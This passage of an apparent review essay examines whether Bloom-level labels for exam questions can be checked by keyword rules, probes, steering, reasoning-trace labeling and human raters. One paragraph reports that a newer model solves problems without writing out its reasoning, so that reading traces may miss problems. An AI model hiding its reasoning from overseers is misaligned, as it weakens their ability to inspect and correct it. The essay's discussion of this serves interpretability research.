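| Evaluate | 188 | 0 | 188 |
| Create | 188 | 0 | 188 |

If this is right, at least 697 of the 1,128 questions (62 percent) came from the students, including every question at the top two levels. A probe could then gain some accuracy, but not very much, just by distinguishing textbook questions from students' questions about computing. A classifier given only the source might label every textbook question "Remember" and every student question "Create", and it would be right at most a third of the time.

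The more serious problem is how the student questions got their labels. Uz Zaman and colleagues used an algorithm that compares the words of each question with a list of Bloom keywords, mostly verbs. A question earns 10 points for a Remember keyword, 20 for Understand, 20 for Apply, 25 for Analyze, 35 for Evaluate and 40 for Create. A keyword that appears at several levels in the published lists counts toward the level it is most commonly associated with. If the stacks item were in this collection, "compare" would decide its score, regardless of what chapter 3 contained. Uz Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword method doesn't account for context and suggest that AI could do better.

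Some scores fit more than one level. A question with 20 points could be at Understand or Apply, and 35 points could come from one Evaluate keyword or from a Remember keyword and an Analyze keyword. Raimondi and Gabbrielli don't explain how they turned scores into levels.

A short program with the keyword list could reproduce the students' scores exactly, so the 73 percent for word counts is not an upper limit on what wording can achieve. The TF-IDF classifier had to learn that list from about 900 questions, and many keywords must have appeared in them only once or not at all. A language model has already learned that "contrast" resembles "compare", and has probably been trained on many lists of Bloom verbs, so its internal activity may simply make the keywords easier to recover. Word counts also did better than sentence embeddings, which suggests that the labels depend on particular words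 more than on general meaning.

The pattern of mistakes has a similar alternative explanation. The share of textbook questions may fall from Remember to Evaluate, which by itself would make neighboring levels look more alike than distant ones. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest that Apply is confused with Create likely because both use imperative phrasing, which is a surface cue. They found no significant difference in length between the levels, but the result was close to the threshold (p = 0.053), so length may have helped a little.

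None of this proves that the probe read only keywords, but probes often learn the wrong thing. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that probes for named concepts can be highly accurate while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with probes meant to detect whether a model treats a statement as true. It cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that such probes failed on material as simple as negated statements, and therefore gives priority to performance on new kinds of data.

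Researchers could do the same for cognitive levels by training the probe on one collection and testing it on another, as Faraji and colleagues did with ordinary Bloom classifiers. An even better test would keep the question fixed. The model could read chapter 3 and then the stacks item, once with a table that lists the differences and once with a table that describes each structure separately. With the first table, the probe's prediction should shift toward Remember if the probe detects what the item demands, but should hardly change if it detects the word "compare".

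### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a probe that passed this test would only show that the level can be read from the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, points out that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) gives an example from another task. Linear probes could read information about the correctness of code from all six code-writing models tested, but pushing the models' activity in the corresponding direction gave no dependable improvement.

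Raimondi and Gabbrielli tried a similar intervention, known as *steering*, on one of their models. They calculated the average activity for Create questions and subtracted the average for the level they started from. While the model processed a question, they added this difference to its residual stream:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{Create}} - \mu_{\text{start}})$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If the model uses this direction to represent cognitive demand, the push should make it treat the question as more demanding.

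They ran the probe on the altered activity to measure the effect. The predicted level rose by about 1 to 1.5 levels on average, and stronger pushes raised it further. (Moving questions from all five lower levels to Create would be an average rise of 3.) But the probe had learned to distinguish the same groups whose averages defined the push. At $\alpha = 1$, the push moves the average Remember question exactly to the average Create question. It would be very surprising if the probe did not then predict a higher level, and its prediction is weak evidence of what the model does next.

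Raimondi and Gabbrielli call the shift necessary but not sufficient for a causal claim. They say no automatic classifier can reliably assign Bloom levels to free text from a steered model, so they give examples of the text instead. In one example, the model without steering wrote a question about the key differences between a histogram and a bar graph. After moderate steering at layer 5, it wrote about the key features of the graph and how to interpret its data. They see this as a move toward analysis and interpretation, but the 2001 taxonomy places both comparing and interpreting under Understand, so the level may not have changed.

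A push at layer 20 produced text such as "Also also the graph graph interpretation interpretation", yet the probe's prediction still shifted to a higher level. This is probably the clearest sign that the prediction can't be used to measure the quality of the model's thinking.

Without a classifier for free text, an experimenter could still ask the model to name the level of a question and steer it while it answers. If steering from Analyze toward Remember changed the label the model writes, and a random push of the same size didn't, this would be evidence that the direction affects classification. Cox and colleagues did much the same with yes-or-no questions. The experiment would also use a task closer to certifying items, since Raimondi and Gabbrielli's models never had to classify anything.

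### Bloom levels in a model's working

Researchers can label a reasoning model's traces without access to the model's internals. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used 3,138 mathematics problems and had Llama 3.3 70B divide each trace into steps, label each step with a Bloom level and give a brief reason. They found several Bloom levels in the traces of every model they studied.

In one problem, a mechanic charges $60 to repair a truck tire and $40 for a car tire, and the question is how much more the mechanic earned on the better of two days. Under the labeling rules, restating the prices is Remember, multiplying 6 by 60 is Apply, and rechecking the sums at the end is Evaluate. A new step starts where the kind of thinking changes, so a step can be a single clause or several sentences. A step that involves more than one kind is labeled with the highest level.

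The labels were very consistent. Two people independently labeled 1,633 steps, and Zoumpoulidi and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 between the two people, 0.92 between the model and one of them, and 0.91 between the model and the other. These figures don't cover the division into steps, which one of the researchers checked by eye in 50 samples. Both people worked from the same instructions as the model, so the agreement shows that the rules are clear enough to follow, but other rules might give different levels.

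Most of the models recalled and interpreted the problem at the start, carried out procedures in the middle and checked results toward the end. They spent more of the trace on Analyze for competition problems than for grade-school problems. Analyze and Understand were also prominent when the models judged whether an argument was logically valid. Putting English adjectives in the right order involved little Apply, and Remember and Understand dominated early on. These differences are consistent with traces reflecting the demands of a question.

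However, the mix of levels depends on which text is labeled. In the hidden working, 19 percent of steps were Evaluate and 13 percent were Analyze. In the solutions the models wrote for the user, Evaluate fell to 5 percent, while Remember and Apply together made up almost three quarters. A lecturer who judged an item by the model's final solution would see much less high-level thinking than one who read the trace.

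Phi-4-reasoning shows how a quirk of style can affect the profile. It had the highest share of Remember steps, 28 percent, with a sharp rise at the end of its traces. When Zoumpoulidi and colleagues read some of these traces, they found that the model often finished by repeatedly restating its answer and the format it would use. The rules count restating as Remember, but repeating an answer doesn't mean that the mathematics problem required more recall.

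Zoumpoulidi and colleagues also checked whether the levels help predict if an answer is correct. They used 9,132 traces, half of them with correct answers. Trace length alone gave an AUC of 0.613 (0.5 would be guessing). Adding the share of each level and the transitions between levels raised the AUC to 0.676, but accuracy rose only from 62.3 to 63.1 percent. So the labels add a little information beyond length.

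### BloomEval and the expected path

*BloomEval* (Duan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by defining the path a solution should follow. Each of its 94,602 mathematics problems has a required Bloom level and a reference solution whose steps move up from Remember toward that level. Of these problems, 74,602 came from existing collections and 20,000 were generated with OpenAI's o1 model to make up for a shortage of Remember and Create questions.

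Three language models labeled the existing problems, with an average kappa of 0.81 against human experts. When all three agreed, experts who checked a sample corrected fewer than 1.5 percent of the labels. When two agreed, experts corrected 7.2 percent. When all three disagreed, a stronger model labeled the problem again, and experts still changed 33.4 percent. Agreement between models helped identify which labels needed human review, at least where everyone followed the same guidelines.

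The benchmark scores a model's working for three faults. A *hierarchy break* means the working never reaches the level the problem requires, a *hierarchy jump* means it skips a level on the way, and *overthinking* means it goes above the required level. One problem, for example, is to prove that if three numbers add up to 6, at least one of them is 2 or more. It is enough to note that if all three were below 2, their sum would be below 6. A solution that uses Lagrange multipliers, a technique from calculus, counts as overthinking.

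Across 14 models, breaks occurred in 7 to 16 percent of correct answers and 25 to 44 percent of incorrect ones. Overthinking was also more common in incorrect answers. Duan and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. But in 12 of the 14 models, jumps were more common in correct answers. A model that skips a step may be taking a competent shortcut, or may have done the step without writing it down. Duan and colleagues concede that an advanced method can be a sign of maturity, but they treat step-by-step progression as the norm, although the order is less strict in the 2001 taxonomy.

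The benchmark also tested whether models can identify the level of a problem. The best model was right 47.6 percent of the time when given only the problem, and 58 percent when also given the steps of the reference solution without their labels. The wording of the steps may explain this gain, so it is only limited support for the view that working reveals the level better than the question does. The steps were written with verbs chosen for each level, such as "recall" for Remember and "verify" for Evaluate, and they were not supposed to go above the level of the problem. A reader with the verb list could therefore often have found the level by looking for the highest-level verb.

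The method depends heavily on these verbs. When Duan and colleagues removed the list from the instructions, agreement between the model's path and the reference path on 400 harder problems fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.42. The choice of list also matters. BloomEval puts "compare" under Evaluate, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues put it under Understand, and the web lists that Stanny collected most often put it under Analyze. A step in which a model compares stacks with queues could therefore get any of three levels, depending on which of these the annotator follows.

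### Thinking, or text that resembles it

A level assigned to a step describes what the model wrote, so "Let me double-check my calculations" looks like evaluation whether or not the model checks anything. Some methods explicitly rely on such wording. *ReflCtrl* (2025) finds where a model reflects on its own work by searching for phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", and uses a language model to validate the results.

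There is some reason to be suspicious of such phrases. About half of the steps near the end of the Qwen models' traces were Evaluate steps. In other experiments, Scalena and colleagues found that models usually settle on an answer around the middle of their reasoning and that much of the later rechecking changes nothing. But a check can be real even if it doesn't change the answer, as when a student checks a sum that is already correct.

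*ReasoningFlow* (2026) provides evidence that some Evaluate steps improve a model's reasoning. When models checked and explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64 to 84 percent. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to be used in reaching the correct final answer (20 percent against 5 percent). An experimenter could test particular checks by changing a number just before the model writes "Let me double-check". The Evaluate label is fair if the model usually notices the error, but not if it approves the wrong number.

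Traces can also leave out reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, a short trace with a single Remember step will be weaker evidence that the model only remembered something.

Even a complete trace would describe the model's thinking rather than a student's. A language model was trained on many comparisons of stacks and queues, so it could answer the stacks item from memory whatever chapter 3 contains, while a beginner might have to work the comparison out. For many textbook questions, the cognitive level inferred from the model's trace would probably be too low for the students who sit the exam.

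Traces can still serve a more modest purpose by helping a lecturer find easier ways to answer an item. Suppose a model receives chapter 3 along with the stacks item, and answers by copying three rows from the table. The lecturer can check whether those rows are a full answer. If they are, a student who has memorized them can answer without analyzing anything, so the item fails as an analysis question. The trace doesn't have to be a faithful record of the model's computation, because the lecturer can verify the route independently. But a trace full of analysis doesn't establish that the item requires analysis, because there may be an easier route that the model didn't take.

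Newer tools try to recover the unwritten part by translating a network's activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training favors informative descriptions because losing too much information leads to a poor reconstruction, but it doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect internal activity directly, because people may catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. If a translation tool described a model's activity on the stacks item as "relating two data structures", a lecturer would have to test that description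 as carefully as a rationale the model wrote itself.

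## Whether a question has one settled cognitive level

No explanation can verify that an item is at the Analyze level if the item has no definite level. This objection applies equally to highlights, rationales and probes, and making them more faithful wouldn't answer it. Whether it holds depends partly on how consistently people label questions. If experts working independently mostly agree on an item's level, a classifier can be right or wrong about it. If they often disagree, a classifier that matches one expert may have learned only that expert's opinion.

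### How far people agree

Two people who both label most questions "Remember" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the following formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each level. If they agree on 74 percent of items and would agree on 30 percent by chance, kappa is 0.44 / 0.70, or about 0.63.

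In *Harnessing LLMs in Curricular Design* (2023), Sridhar, Doyle and colleagues had GPT-4 write 127 learning objectives for a university course on artificial intelligence. Three computer science graduate students assigned the objectives to the six Bloom levels, and their average kappa was only 0.31. The raters weren't teaching specialists, and an objective can be harder to place than a question because it may name several activities. One objective covered both evaluating computer vision models and developing ways to improve them.

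Agreement was apparently higher in *MoocRadar* (2023), a collection of 2,513 exercise questions from Chinese online courses. Yu and colleagues assigned two annotators to each question and report a "consistency mean" of 0.738, but they don't name the statistic. If it is the share of questions on which the annotators agreed, kappa would be lower, as in the example above.

Yu and colleagues also used text mining to find typical verbs for each level, and gave them to the annotators as trigger words. When two labels were one level apart, the higher one became the final label. Suppose one annotator knew that the table in chapter 3 lists the differences between stacks and queues and chose Remember, while the other didn't know and chose Understand. The rule would discard the better-informed label and record the stacks item as Understand.

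Specialists disagree too. In *Investigating Methods for Mapping Learning Objectives to Bloom's Revised Taxonomy*, Kolagar, Zalkow and Zarcone (2025) asked five experts in university teaching to label 35 learning objectives from German course descriptions with one or more levels each. Their agreement was 0.76 by Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle more than two raters. This is fairly high, but some objectives received very mixed labels. For one about Greek literature, all five experts chose Remember, four chose Analyze, four chose Create, three chose Evaluate, and two each chose Understand and Apply. One expert was unsure where to put the verb "reflect".

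Exam questions tend to be more specific than course objectives, and several pairs of raters have labeled them fairly consistently. In *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*, two of the researchers sorted statistics questions into three levels with a kappa of 0.67. Two raters reached 0.81 on the questions in *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology*. *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* reports a weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, of 0.782 for medical exam questions.

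These figures are too high for levels to be arbitrary. But they don't establish that the labels are correct, because two colleagues who follow the same guide may agree on a label that other teachers would reject. Even the highest figures leave many questions in dispute. The two biology raters initially disagreed on 12 percent of questions, which would be 60 in a bank of 500.

### One verb at several levels

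Verb lists disagree too much to make labeling easy. Stanny found 433 different verbs in the thirty web lists, and 197 of them (45.5 percent) appeared at two or more levels. "Choose", "relate" and "select" appeared at all six. No verb was at the same level in all thirty lists. Some of the disagreement is due to ambiguous verbs such as "rewrite", which can mean copying a text or revising it.

British universities have the same problem. *A Pragmatic Master List of Action Verbs for Bloom's Taxonomy* (2020) compares 47 lists, nearly all from university websites, which contain 401 verbs in total. Of these, 251 appeared at only one level, but this is weak evidence of agreement because 214 of them, including "tweet" and "google", were in five lists or fewer. "Select", "explain", "relate" and "arrange" appeared at all six levels. Over half of the lists cited no source for the taxonomy.

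The study also builds a master list by majority vote. The list puts "compare" under Analysis, unlike the 2001 book. Such a vote can give universities a common convention, but it can't establish what a student has to do to answer a question.

This matters for anyone who judges a classifier against human labels. If annotators put the stacks item at Analyze because their verb list puts "compare" there, a classifier that uses only the verb will reproduce their label. An attribution that highlights "Compare" will be faithful and will match the annotators' reason. The labels, the prediction and the attribution will then all agree, although nobody has checked chapter 3.

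Not all labels depend this much on verbs. When Kolagar and colleagues matched the words of their 35 objectives against a list of Bloom verbs, the results agreed only moderately with the experts' choices (F1 of 0.45 to 0.54, depending on the matching method), partly because verbs such as "design" can fit several levels. The experts must therefore have considered more than the list.

### Five collections, one classifier

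The best evidence on how classifiers handle questions labeled by other people comes from Faraji and colleagues, who tested each classifier on collections it wasn't trained on. The five collections contain 4,179 questions and are named here after their lead authors. The researchers converted all labels to the 2001 levels and set aside 20 percent of each training collection for testing.

Besides BERT, they tried a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of statistical model, using word counts with extra weight on verbs. Its F1 was 0.68 to 0.82 on the collection it was trained on and fell by an average of 0.25 on the others, close to BERT's drop of 0.28. The table compares BERT with GPT-5, which had no special training for the task. The third column contains averages calculated from the published scores.

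| Collection | BERT trained on the same collection | BERT trained on another collection (average) | GPT-5 without examples | GPT-5 with selected examples and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahya (600 questions) | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Sangodiah (415) | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Mohammed (126) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gani (1,200) | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Scaria (1,838, written by language models) | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

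Faraji and colleagues blame differences between teachers' standards, which could cause such losses. For example, one teacher might follow the 2001 book and put "compare" questions at Understand, while another follows the web lists and puts them at Analyze. A classifier that had learned the first teacher's standard perfectly would misclassify all of these questions in the second teacher's collection, and better training on the first collection wouldn't help.

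But the classifier could also lose accuracy even if the two teachers had the same standard. Perhaps most Analyze questions in one course mention a diagram, and the classifier has learned to look for the word "diagram", which would not help in a course without diagrams. Both problems can occur together, and they are hard to separate for verbs. A classifier may learn the shortcut that "compare" means Analyze, which may then fail because another teacher labels such questions differently.

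The teachers could test this by labeling each other's questions. If Yahya's team labeled the Gani questions and matched the existing labels with an F1 of only about 0.6, different standards could explain nearly all of BERT's drop in performance between those collections. With an F1 of 0.9, most of the drop would have to come from the classifier. Faraji and colleagues didn't collect such labels, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

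Their own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. GPT-5 was given no examples, so it had no information about any particular teacher's standard, yet its scores were similar on all five collections and never fell below 0.71. A single reading of the taxonomy could hardly do so well on all five if the standards had little in common. BERT's averages were far lower, at 0.51 to 0.59, so different standards probably explain only part of its loss. However, GPT-5 may have seen some of the older collections during training, which would inflate its scores.

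Small training sets also contributed. The BERT classifier trained on the Mohammed collection, which has only about 100 questions, averaged 0.38 on the other four collections. Classifiers trained on the Sangodiah collection did well on the Gani questions, where BERT lost only 0.04 and the SVM gained 0.02. Faraji and colleagues suggest that the Sangodiah collection already covers the variety of the Gani questions. Sangodiah also co-authored the Gani collection, so the two collections may share a labeling standard or some questions.

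The last column of the table shows how much a teacher's standard can help. For each collection, two experienced teachers chose up to ten example questions per level and the typical verbs for that level. Adding both to the prompt raised GPT-5's score on every collection. The examples added 0.04 to 0.07 and the verbs up to 0.05, although the verbs made no difference on the Scaria collection. The scores cover all questions in each collection, which may include the examples. This would matter most for the Mohammed collection, where sixty examples would be nearly half the questions.

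The gain is good evidence that GPT-5 can adapt to local labels, but it is less clear what the model adapts to. If a teacher's list has "compare" under Analyze, GPT-5 is more likely to put the stacks item there, and this will match the teacher's label whatever the table in chapter 3 contains. Faraji and colleagues have built a tool that extracts verbs from a teacher's own examples and adds them to the prompt. Fifty people recruited online found it easy to use, but the study didn't check whether the tool's labels for their questions were right.

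### What people do when they answer

Even perfect agreement between labelers wouldn't show that students use the level on the label. *A Pragmatic Master List of Action Verbs for Bloom's Taxonomy* quotes a 1956 passage in which Bloom and his colleagues recognized this problem. In their example, two students solve the same algebra problem, but one remembers it from class while the other has never seen it and reasons from general principles. Telling which kind of thinking occurred requires knowing each student's background.

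Researchers can investigate this with *think-aloud* studies, in which people describe their thoughts while they work or soon afterward. *Comparing Cognitive Representations of Test Developers and Students on a Mathematics Test* (Gierl, 1997) had thirty seventh-grade students think aloud as they solved mathematics problems, and sorted their thinking into Bloom levels. The students' thinking matched the level the question writers had expected only 53.7 percent of the time. The rate differed between high and low achievers and between the two areas of mathematics on the test. Gierl concluded that the taxonomy doesn't accurately predict how students will think. The figure isn't corrected for chance, and thirty students from one grade are a small sample, but it is direct evidence about thinking, not just wording.

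Durning, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, studied 22 qualified specialists in internal medicine. The doctors answered 32 national exam questions, each of which described a patient and asked for the most likely diagnosis. Such questions are supposed to require at least some deliberate comparison of possible diagnoses. Afterward the doctors explained how they had answered.

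The doctors reached 56 percent of their correct answers just by recognizing a familiar pattern of symptoms, only 7 percent by deliberate comparison alone, and 30 percent by a mixture of the two. Wrong answers involved more deliberate comparison (16 percent) and more guessing (17 percent). Durning and colleagues infer that a question's difficulty depends on who is answering. Its cognitive level probably does too. Recognizing a pattern in a new patient is very different from the analysis that the question was meant to test, though it isn't quite Remember in Bloom's sense either.

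After reading each question, the doctors had at most seven seconds to choose an option, which may have favored quick recognition. Durning and colleagues also didn't test beginners on the same questions. Stringer, Santen and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Bloom's Taxonomy in Multiple Choice Questions*, offer some evidence from 137 first-year medical students. Six clinicians and educators had agreed on which of twenty practice questions were lower-order (Remember or Understand) and which were higher-order (the other four levels). After answering each question, the students classified it themselves.

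On average, students agreed with the staff on 70.2 percent of questions. Students who answered a question wrongly had about three times the odds of calling it higher-order, and less confident students were also more likely to do so. The staff considered one question higher-order, but only 1.5 percent of students got it wrong and 81 percent called it lower-order. Stringer and colleagues think the students recognized a pattern, although the students may have assumed that an easy question must be lower-order. This study recorded opinions about the questions, so it is weaker evidence about thinking than a think-aloud study.

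Question writers still have some influence. *The impact of two multiple-choice question formats on the problem-solving strategies* reports a think-aloud study of novices and experts in which both formats could prompt higher-order diagnostic thinking. It attributes this more to careful wording than to the number of answer options. A lecturer can make analysis more likely, but can't guarantee it for a student who already knows the answer.

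### What testing standards ask for

Psychologists who design tests call this kind of information *evidence based on response processes*. This evidence concerns the fit between the ability a test is meant to measure and what people do when they answer. The term comes from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint guide by three American professional associations for education, psychology and measurement (AERA, APA and NCME). In *Validity evidence based on response processes*, Padilla and Benítez (2014) explain how the 1999 edition of the guide introduced it as a separate source of evidence.

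Under Standard 1.8 of that edition, anyone whose use of a test relies on an assumption about test takers' cognitive operations should support that assumption with theoretical or empirical evidence. The claim that a question tests analysis relies on such an assumption. Examiners can support it by asking students how they reached their answers, keeping records of drafts, or measuring eye movements and response times, but they rarely do. Padilla and Benítez cite a review in which only 1.8 percent of papers on test validity examined response processes.

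A model's explanation for the label "Analyze" might count as evidence of this kind about a judge, but not about students, because no student has answered anything. The 1999 edition extends the idea to people who evaluate test takers' work, and Padilla and Benítez include experts who review a test's content. Researchers can ask whether these experts apply the intended criteria or are influenced by something irrelevant. A classifier that labels items does a similar job, so a faithful attribution or rationale could help answer the same question about it. Institutions would still need students' responses to learn how students think.

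### Fewer levels and local rules

Defenders of level labels can reply that these problems come from having too many levels. Many disagreements are between neighboring levels. *Associations between item characteristics and statistical performance* had three people code questions from paediatrics exams, and 40 percent of their disagreements were one level apart on Bloom's taxonomy or on a scale of clinical relevance. Probes also tend to confuse neighboring levels. An institution could merge the levels into lower-order and higher-order, or follow the National Board of Medical Examiners, which writes exams for American medical students and distinguishes only recall from application of knowledge.

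Sridhar and colleagues' results seem to support this, but their two agreement figures measure different things. Average agreement among the three students was 0.31 on six levels. Agreement between the students' majority vote and a BERT classifier was 0.62 on two groups, Remember and Understand against the rest. Taking a majority vote removes some individual errors, so part of the increase may not come from using fewer levels.

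Merging levels can't reduce the share of items on which people agree, because any two labels that matched before will still match. It can reduce kappa, because chance agreement also rises. The biology raters agreed on 86 percent of items with two groups, compared with 88 percent with the Bloom levels, and their kappa was 0.71 instead of 0.81. The share could fall because, instead of merging whole levels, they divided Apply questions between the lower and higher groups, which required an extra decision about each one.

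They solved this with their own rule, which counted an Apply question as higher-order if it took two or more cognitive steps, unless a student could avoid the second step or replace it with a memorized procedure. Finding the relevant facts in a long word problem didn't count as a step. This rule is better than a list of verbs because it makes raters consider the work a question requires. But the raters adopted it while settling their disagreements, so 86 percent and 0.71 don't show how well it works on new questions.

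Using fewer levels doesn't necessarily settle which level a verb belongs to. When Stanny merged the six levels into three, the share of verbs in only one category rose from 54.5 to 70.2 percent, but 38 verbs still appeared in all three, and these were among the most common. Using two levels wouldn't settle the stacks item either if the boundary ran between Understand and Apply. With a table that describes each structure separately, a lecturer who follows the 2001 book would call the item lower-order, while one who follows the web lists would call it higher-order.

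A boundary between Remember and everything above it would avoid this dispute, because both lecturers could agree on the item once they had read chapter 3. They would also have to specify which students they mean, since a student who compared stacks and queues in an earlier course might remember the answer anyway. A suitable local rule might be that an item counts as recall if the assigned reading states the answer. Two lecturers using the book could apply this rule to the stacks item in a minute and would seldom have reason to disagree.

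## Whether verbs and other surface cues drive the label

A rule that depends on what the assigned reading states only helps someone who has the reading. Most classifiers receive just the item, so they have to infer its level from the wording, which often works. Suppose a course has 100 questions that begin with "Compare", and 90 of them make students work out the comparison, which the lecturer counts as analysis. A classifier that relies on this superficial cue and labels all 100 "Analyze" will be right 90 times.

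The other ten are questions that students can answer from memory, like the stacks item when the table already lists the differences. The cue is misleading for these questions, which are the most important ones for a check on cognitive levels to catch.

The same cue can become much less reliable when a language model writes the questions. A model asked for analysis questions may begin every one with "Compare", even when the rest of the question doesn't call for analysis. If only 60 of 100 such questions call for analysis, a classifier that follows the verb will still label all 100 as analysis. The verb then reflects what the lecturer requested, so the lecturer learns nothing new from the label.

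Some research measures success by the surface cue itself. *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (2026) uses "verb compliance" to judge whether generated questions match their intended Bloom level. Small models scored consistently high, even with less specific prompts. But if "compare" is on the list of verbs for Analyze, the stacks item complies regardless of what chapter 3 contains.

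### Multiple-choice questions without the usual verbs

If verbs largely determined the level, a simple verb list should classify questions well. Botas, Peixoto and Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *BERT-Based Classification of Cross-Linguistic MCQs According to the Bloom Taxonomy*, using 4,211 multiple-choice questions, mainly about science and economics. They used only the first four levels because just 182 questions in their sources were at Evaluate or Create. Their baseline program searched each question for keywords, such as "define" for Remember or "solve" for Apply. It used tie-breaking rules for words like "compare", which was on the lists for both Understand and Analyze.

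The keyword-matching program's scores were all close to 0.2, while guessing among four levels would be right 25 percent of the time. More than 80 percent of the Remember, Understand and Apply questions contained no listed keyword, and neither did about 74 percent of the Analyze questions. When the program did find a keyword, it chose Apply far too often, perhaps because the Apply list included everyday words such as "use" and "make".

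The program may also have discarded some of its best evidence, because it removed stop words (very common words) before matching. The Remember list included "what", "which" and "who", and standard stop-word lists include all three. Keyword rules have done better elsewhere. *Question classification based on Bloom's taxonomy cognitive domain* describes an early system that could classify only Knowledge questions, and a second system whose rules about words and short phrases reached an average F1 of 86 percent on programming questions. The second system had only 135 questions, all from one subject, so its rules could fit them closely.

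Botas and colleagues also trained several versions of BERT on the same questions. Their accuracy was about 0.70, compared with 0.41 for always answering "Understand", the most common level. Including the answer options raised the English BERT model's accuracy by only 0.002. Botas and colleagues conclude that the task needs models that capture context and meaning.

BERT clearly learned something that the verb list lacks, but it may not have learned to recognize the kind of thinking a question demands. A model can also learn from length, format, topic and hundreds of phrases that no list of Bloom verbs includes. The baseline's poor performance therefore rules out little more than this particular list as an explanation for BERT's accuracy.

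### Format, length and topic

Two of these other cues vary strongly with level in the same collection.

| Level | Questions | Fill-in-the-blank | Average length of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 1,132 | 49% | 92 characters |
| Understand | 1,737 | 46% | 119 characters |
| Apply | 335 | 28% | 206 characters |
| Analyze | 1,007 | 25% | 214 characters |

The counts imply that Understand is the most common level both for fill-in-the-blank questions (47 percent) and for the others (37 percent), so a classifier given only the format would predict Understand for every question. Format could still affect a close decision, because Analyze accounts for 15 percent of fill-in-the-blank questions and 30 percent of the rest. Length can't determine the level by itself either, since it varies a great deal within each level, especially Analyze.

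Topic may be a stronger cue. One of the two sources was EduQG, a collection of questions from mostly scientific textbooks. Of its 903 labeled questions, 660 are at Remember and only 19 at Analyze. If Botas and colleagues used all 903, nearly every Analyze question came from the other source, which covers economics and organizational behavior. A classifier that labeled every EduQG question "Remember" and all others "Understand" would be right about 54 percent of the time. It would only need to recognize the source, which it might do from a few words about cells or market prices.

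Botas and colleagues compared accuracy across question formats and subjects. In one run, the English model was right on 72 percent of fill-in-the-blank questions and 68 percent of the others, and most subjects differed by only about 0.02. Such comparisons help find groups of questions that the classifier handles badly, but similar accuracy in two groups doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the difference between them. It could treat a blank as evidence for Remember and its absence as evidence for Analyze, and be about equally accurate on both groups.

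The error profiling doesn't include token attributions, so it can't show which words the models relied on. Attributions would have been particularly easy to interpret for the fill-in-the-blank format, because the software replaced every blank with the same special marker. A high attribution score for that marker would have been a good reason to investigate further.

Attribution is less useful for showing whether length drives the label. In their 2025 study of 3,691 generated questions, Yaacoub and colleagues found that questions became longer and harder to read as the intended level rose. They think this reflects greater cognitive demands. A simple statistical model using only length and similar measures did best on Knowledge, with an F1 of 0.83, but scored only 0.52 on Analysis and 0.44 on Synthesis. These measures therefore mostly separated recall from the other levels.

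DistilBERT did much better on the two harder levels, with 0.79 and 0.84, so it must have used more than length. It still might not have needed to understand the task. Overall, a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features of a text as independent of each other, was right 79 percent of the time, a linear support vector classifier 83 percent, and DistilBERT 91 percent. DistilBERT clearly improved on the simpler methods, but they could already use much of the pattern left by the verbs in the prompts.

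The link between length and level may come from how models write. An and Wang found that items a model labelled hard had longer questions and answer options than those it labelled easy, and more of their questions contained a digit. These difficulty labels closely followed the model's Bloom labels, so length probably rose with Bloom level too. Yet students found items with longer options slightly easier (a correlation of −0.18 with difficulty). Difficulty is not the same as cognitive level, but this result is a reason to doubt that longer items require more thinking. A classifier trained on such items could learn the generator's tendency to write longer items for higher levels.

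### A question that changed level in translation

Botas and colleagues also translated the questions into Brazilian Portuguese and trained separate models on them. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 0.69, but the English and Portuguese models disagreed on the labels for five of the thirty test questions that the researchers show side by side.

One of these was a fill-in-the-blank Remember question about a firm. In English, the blank came at the end of the sentence, after "the firm's", but Portuguese word order put it before the words for "of the firm". The English model scored Remember at 0.56 and Understand at 0.44, while the Portuguese model scored them at 0.17 and 0.82.

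Botas and colleagues suggest that the new word order weakened a cue about the relationship between the firm and the missing term. Their explanation is plausible, and neither version contained any of the main listed keywords. If they are right, the label depended on a detail of grammar that did not affect what a student had to remember.

But the two scores came from two models, each trained on its own language. The English model was also close to undecided, so retraining it from a different random starting point might have changed its answer. A fairer test would give one model two English versions, one with the blank at the end and one with it in the middle. If the label changed consistently across many such pairs, the position of the blank would be a real cue.

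### Verbs that fail on new questions

A cue that works well in exams may fail elsewhere. For *YouLeQD*, Ming, Sharma and Noh (2025) trained a RoBERTa-based classifier on exam questions whose verbs closely matched the usual Bloom lists. They added training questions from GPT-4o, using a prompt that also listed verbs for each level. They then applied the classifier to 57,242 questions from comments on YouTube lectures.

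To see which verbs went with which predicted level, they calculated *pointwise mutual information*:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{P(w, c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

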